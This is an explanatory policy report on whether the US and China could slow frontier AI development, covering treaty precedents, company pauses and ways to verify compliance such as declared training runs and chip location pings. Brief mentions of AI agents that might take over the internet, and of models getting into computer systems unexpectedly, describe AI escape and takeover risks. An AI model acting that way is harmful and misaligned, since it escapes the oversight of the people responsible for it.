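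These statements are evidence, though not conclusive, against the assumption that the major powers prefer mutual restraint. A government that would accept a joint limit still has reason to deny that it would ever slow down, because looking eager weakens its position in the talks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins thinks Trump and Xi could make room for a slowdown without first agreeing on rules, simply by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Trump's remark about AI being "too super" comes close to that.

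### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. In November 2013, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss them. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

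If negotiators on frontier AI also took two years to draft their text, part of it could be out of date when they finished. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, a compute threshold that seemed right when drafting began would be 36 times too high by the end.

The weapons talks are slow because more than 120 countries take part and decide by consensus. Two governments can move faster when both want a result. American and Soviet negotiators began their first talks on limiting long-range missiles in November 1969, and their leaders signed agreements in May 1972. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel only four months after agreeing on a dialogue, but the channel does not require either country to give anything up.

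### A ban without the major powers

Governments that want stricter rules can also negotiate outside a stalled forum. In 2006, members of the same conventional weapons convention failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate separately. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December.

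The Convention on Cluster Munitions now has more than 110 members. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, almost 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million small bombs. The treaty may also have influenced countries that stayed out. The last American manufacturer, Textron, said in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, though it was also losing orders.

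The United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia has used the weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, because it feared Russia. The treaty worked well among countries that felt safe without the weapons, but it did not restrain the armies most likely to fight a large war.

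A similar coalition could ban some uses of AI, such as weapons that attack people without human approval, and might make those uses disreputable in other countries. It could not directly delay frontier models, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them.

A coalition on AI could have one source of power that the cluster munitions group lacked. If it included the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, it would control most of the bottlenecks in chipmaking and could ask buyers for restraint in return for supplies. These suppliers depend heavily on American technology, and all except the Netherlands have American military support against China or North Korea, so they would be unlikely to use that power against the United States. They could more easily help enforce limits that the United States had already accepted.

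### Restraint by companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Public alarm rose in September after Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then called for companies to slow their progress. He predicted that without an agreement, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development should slow, and Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

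CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House accord of 29 September. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, all by the end of December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have a committee of independent board members review compliance by then. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed, but each company chooses and pays its own. The accord does not limit what the companies may train.

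*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published by Amodei on 30 November, proposes a stronger arrangement. The law would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That objection has some force against costly paperwork, but less against a waiting period, which would affect only the companies with the strongest models.

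Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

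A simple example shows how six weeks can shrink so much. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being the first company to develop a dangerous capability, and the next company is always ten days behind. In three cases out of four, Anthropic's delay changes nothing because another company gets there first. In the fourth, the delay gains ten days. The average gain is therefore 2.5 days, even if Anthropic waits a year. These numbers are invented and the forecasters' model is more detailed, but any company that slows down alone faces the same limit.

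The forecast measures only the delay. Anthropic may also use the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, and it has shown that a leading company can postpone a large training run. Rivals might follow its example. But in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to make unsafe choices after their opponent had, so a company that sees others racing has little encouragement to wait.

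If all the leading American companies paused together, the next developer would probably be Chinese and several months behind, so a six-week pause could delay dangerous capabilities by most of six weeks. But rivals who agree to hold back products risk breaking American competition law, so the companies would probably need the US government to approve their agreement or impose the pause. A pause longer than China's lag would also need the Chinese government's cooperation.

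## Whether compliance could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, each would want proof that the other was keeping it. Inspectors could probably check what large, declared data centres were doing, though several of the tools are unfinished. Ruling out secret data centres would be much harder. Inspectors might also learn a rival's military and commercial secrets, and governments have rejected arms agreements for that reason.

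### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often gain by agreeing to limit them, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a government could end that fear by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere. They argue that governments refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that help in a war, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

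In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each period, the first state can spend k on a secret weapons effort, which succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states S by sparing them an arms race or war, and the watcher can offer up to that amount as a reward for complying. The new weapon would be worth G to the state that built it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state complies if

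[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1.

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period | Lowest chance of detection that deters it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 88% |

A state that could build a decisive AI system quickly would need much closer watching than one that needed years. Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected, but they also show the inspecting state where its rival is weak. If they show too much, the inspecting state does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the access that reassures one side is no more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would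 always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three rivalries. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors although he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how he protected himself. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war, but it is hard to be sure because the United States wanted Saddam gone anyway.

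Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Several states cheated on the size of their ships, as Downs and colleagues point out, but they could not easily hide an extra one. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. France wanted inspections of armies and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military supplies were, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection.

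American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with medium-range missiles, which were small, mobile and hard to see from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead gave inspectors access to one missile factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but the sensor could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

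AI inspectors would want a similar device that recognises a forbidden training run and reveals nothing else. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anyone has an equivalent for judging whether an AI system is dangerous. Counting computation is more like counting neutrons, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity, but the amount of computation only roughly indicates what a model will be able to do.

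The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Some of the cases also have other explanations. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites, while Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe puts more weight on a change in the missiles themselves.

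### Where AI training fits

In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for space missions and nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could then tell the missiles from the space rockets without visiting. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to check compliance with an agreement limiting it. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology see many unrelated secrets.

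They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used for many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

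Satellites moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, confident that they could recognise such a weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armies and companies depended on satellites for many things. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

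Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, the hardest category. This placement can't be tested directly with their data, because they rated weapons and the vehicles that carry them but left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. They also did the rating themselves.

A limit on training compute would make violations somewhat easier to detect than they are for most dead-zone technologies, because it applies to every large training run, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the everyday running of models. Inspections could also expose secrets, as they could with other dead-zone technologies, because one data centre may serve consumers, intelligence agencies and the military.

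Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to restrict what states do with such technologies, since other countries can observe the effects. But those countries could respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if nobody could control the system.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that they also disagreed about procedures and wording, but treats the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government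 would accept.

Science could not settle the dispute because seismologists could calculate the chance of finding a secret test but not decide how high that chance needed to be. As an invented example, suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance.

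Political opponents can exploit such doubt. A country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, though nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Critics of a test ban assumed that muffling would work well and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult muffling would be and what a country would risk by cheating.

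Negotiators on AI would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. A government that feared superintelligence might accept a 55% chance of detection if the alternative was no inspections, even though its critics could always describe another way to cheat.

### One agreement, step by step

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and carry out no such run without monitoring. Either could still train whatever it liked. The aim is to prevent surprise, so the agreement requires less restraint than a ceiling would. Daley leaves the amount open; suppose it is 10^26 operations. The agreement would then work roughly as follows:

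1. **Counting.** The two governments agree on which chips count and how to add up their work. At the usual training speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 29 days.
2. **Reporting.** National law requires AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that they cannot alter without leaving traces. They send a narrow part of those records to a technical office that the two governments run together.
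3. **Comparing.** The office compares the records with lists of chips and with other evidence, such as electricity use and satellite images.
4. **Visiting.** If something does not match, the office asks for managed access, meaning a visit during which the host can shield unrelated equipment and files.
5. **Responding.** The governments apply consequences they agreed on beforehand.

Comparing what the chips could have done with what their owner recorded would resemble the IAEA's accounting for plutonium. In a month, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 operations. If the owner's records explain 90% of that, 10^25 operations are unaccounted for, and inspectors would want to know whether the chips were idle or working on something undeclared. Measurement errors matter more when the threshold is low. A 5% error would leave about 5 × 10^24 operations in doubt, which is tolerable under a threshold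 of 10^26 but is five times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A breach could be discovered if power records showed that supposedly idle chips were in heavy use, if chips went missing from a list, or if an employee disclosed it. An undeclared data centre would send no records, so finding it would depend on intelligence agencies. The two governments would also need help from any other country that hosted the chips or rented them out.

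Inspectors checking even an honest declaration might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what models they are training. The inspectors could then work out which data centres do military work, where a country's computing would fail in a crisis, and how a leading company organises its research.

Daley assumes that both governments want warning badly enough to accept some of this, which might be true if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country behind would welcome the warning, while the leader would have little reason to join.

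### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can let inspectors learn more with less access, but argues that the software that spots a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. Regular reports on how busy the chips are, for example, might reveal when a company runs its main experiments. A rival could store those reports and analyse them with better AI years later, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems could learn from them.

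A government worried about spying would hand over less data, which would leave more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which would make the first government more worried about spying.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows when this would prevent an agreement. Suppose inspectors need 40% of a site's records to be confident, and the owner can safely reveal 50%. Better software reduces what the inspectors need to 30%, but it also lets them infer so much that the owner can safely reveal only 25%. The improvement makes an agreement impossible because the inspectors now need more than the owner can safely reveal.

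These numbers are invented, and Daley does not show that the second effect will be larger. The missile sensor in the INF Treaty made agreement easier because its designers limited what it could measure. Daley wants a similar limit for AI, called filterability, under which the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what has left the building. Researchers have tested a way to limit information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a hostile state.

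Daley also recommends that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods before negotiators commit themselves. Scientists did this for nuclear testing from the 1970s, and the later test-ban treaty used much of their work, but the process took two decades. AI researchers would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### Finding chips that already exist

A declaration agreement could begin with known companies and data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require governments to find AI chips already in private hands. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from employees. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

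Owners would have to move any cluster above the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. A cluster at the limit would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. They also argue that even a small fraction of the world's chips could be dangerous if it was enough to train superintelligence.

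Inspectors would at first stay at the monitored sites, mainly to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones above the limits. Chips might later report this themselves through tamper-resistant components, so fewer inspectors would have to visit. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

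Scher and colleagues would introduce the treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence. They admit that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could misuse their new powers. The treaty would also leave the chips intact, so a country that openly withdrew could quickly put its chips back to work. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of today's AI.

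### Checking limits on research

Governments also need a way to check compliance with the research ban in the draft treaty. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are being used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

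Governments could adopt some verification measures quickly because they already use them elsewhere. America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors have worked full time at American nuclear plants since 1978. Under an AI treaty, governments could offer whistleblowers similar rewards and give their families asylum, or station auditors inside leading AI companies. Other measures need more development. For example, an AI system could check a company's code and report only whether the company broke the rules, but inspectors would have to be sure that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated its result.

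The difficulty of detecting small experiments is a serious weakness. The paper cites a study which found that the developers of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the ideas behind them. Eight is half of what the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, and according to the paper, no known method could reliably find all clusters that small. However, researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, so a secret group might want to use a big, monitored data centre, where inspectors could notice the new method.

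A ban might still discourage most researchers. The paper offers a guess, without supporting data, that making the research illegal would reduce the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. The actual reduction would depend on how seriously governments enforced the law.

Many of these checks assume that people do the research. Employees can report a secret project, talk in an interview or refuse to join, but copies of an AI system are much harder to notice. Once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs mainly chips and a capable model, which is why the paper describes undeclared data centres as the hardest problem. Governments will be less able to rely on whistleblowers the longer they wait.

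### Checking where chips are

All these plans require governments to know where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines ways to find out, mainly to enforce American export controls. It compares visits to data centres, having owners mail in chips, video calls, inventory software and automatic location systems by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

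According to the interview by Tavenner, only visits and one automatic method, pinging, met all four requirements. In pinging, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's distance, because network traffic can also cause delays.

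A rack of chips that Gigabyte sent to Malaysia turned up in Shanghai, roughly 3,700 kilometres away. A server in Malaysia would have to wait at least 37 milliseconds for a reply from Shanghai, while a chip that had stayed near the server could reply within a few milliseconds.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They recommend pings supplemented by a few visits. Visits remain useful because someone has to investigate when a chip responds strangely or not at all.

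The checks also have weaknesses. A ping system identifies a chip by a secret key stored in it, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who holds the chip might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, which worked up to 100% of the time in small tests. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location would not show whom it serves, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

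In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would require location checks on AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Nvidia had earlier built optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with the company's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States secret access, which Nvidia denied. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill does not require a switch for disabling chips remotely.

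China would be very unlikely to accept a system that American companies ran alone. A treaty would need servers that both governments trusted and would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. It would also have to meet a higher standard than export controls, which can succeed by disrupting large smuggling rings, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. A treaty might fail because of one missing cluster.

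### What exists and what might break

| Part of a monitoring system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellites, spying, interviews, rewards for whistleblowers | In use for other purposes |
| Visits to check exported chips | In use by American officials |
| Filters that detect forbidden uses of a model | In use by AI companies, but outsiders cannot confirm that they cover everything |
| Location checks by ping | Demonstrated; American law does not yet require them |
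| Identifying chips by differences in their hardware | Small-scale tests |
| Methods that limit what monitoring reveals | Tested on six narrow tasks |
| Proof of which data a company used in training | Early research |
| Tamper-resistant chips that report whether they are training a model | Proposal |
| A joint inspectorate and a full count of the world's AI chips | Proposal |

The parts of a verification system that already exist are mostly good at finding people, buildings and shipments. Governments would depend on the less developed parts to check what a chip is computing without learning its owner's secrets.

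Even a finished system for checking compliance would have to cope with better training methods, training spread across several sites, and improvements that developers make after training.

| Design | Better training methods | Training spread over several sites | Improvements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | Both governments must keep lowering the threshold | The office needs records from every site and country | Missed |
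| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The research ban should slow them | Inspectors can see it at monitored sites but not at hidden ones | Mostly missed |
| Limits on research | Covered, but small experiments are hard to find | Governments could ban research into such methods | Partly covered, if inspectors also monitor how people use models |
| Location checks | No help; each missing chip matters more | They show where chips are, not whether they work together | No help |

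If the treaty allowed it, a joint office could lower the threshold every few months to keep up with rising efficiency, but each reduction would bring more companies under inspection and expose more secrets. These drawbacks are the best argument for limiting research too, even though governments would have trouble checking compliance with those limits.

None of the designs deals well with improvements after training, such as longer reasoning or better tools, because there is no new training run to declare. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. If one already exists, they accept that governments would have to control how people run it, which would be far more intrusive.

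### Whether detection would come in time

Investigators often find good evidence of a violation only after it has happened. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes how a group called UnemploymentLabs examined published weights for traces of the chips used to train them. The group found that the traces in several Chinese models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it acknowledges that this does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The method also works only after a developer has published a model's weights, when it is too late to keep the model from spreading.

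Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Copying a terabyte of weights to another building takes about 13 minutes at 10 billion bits a second. Developers also save unfinished versions as they train, so stopping a run near the end may leave them with a model almost as good as the finished one.

The available time depends mainly on how many chips the cheat has. The table uses a run of 10^26 operations and assumes that a year of progress cuts the computation needed for the same result to one-sixth.

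| Chips (H100s) | Time to finish now | Time to finish a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 12 hours |

Monthly reports would be useless against the largest clusters. Daley recommends continuous checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Both depend on unfinished tools. If the tools work, these measures could give a few days' or weeks' warning at declared sites, except for the very largest clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would more likely use an undeclared site. A hidden site with 100,000 chips draws so much power that satellites and spies would have a good chance of detecting it, though perhaps not within a month. A site with a few thousand chips would be easier to miss.

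Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. Daley suggests penalties that escalate from closer inspections to the loss of market access. Under the draft treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the offending project by other means, much like the sabotage that "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on. Those steps might work against a small country, but if the United States or China cheated, no higher authority could punish it. The other could threaten to resume its own training, which would deter a rival that feared a race but not one that expected to win.

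Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so if a project needed only weeks, the realistic choices would be to sabotage the chips, attack the site or persuade the government to switch the chips off. Each requires leaders to trust the evidence enough to risk a war, and an ambiguous signal from a data centre might not convince them before the training run ended. The treaty would give them more time if it kept large numbers of chips from being ready to train, for instance by separating them into small clusters that engineers would need months to reconnect.
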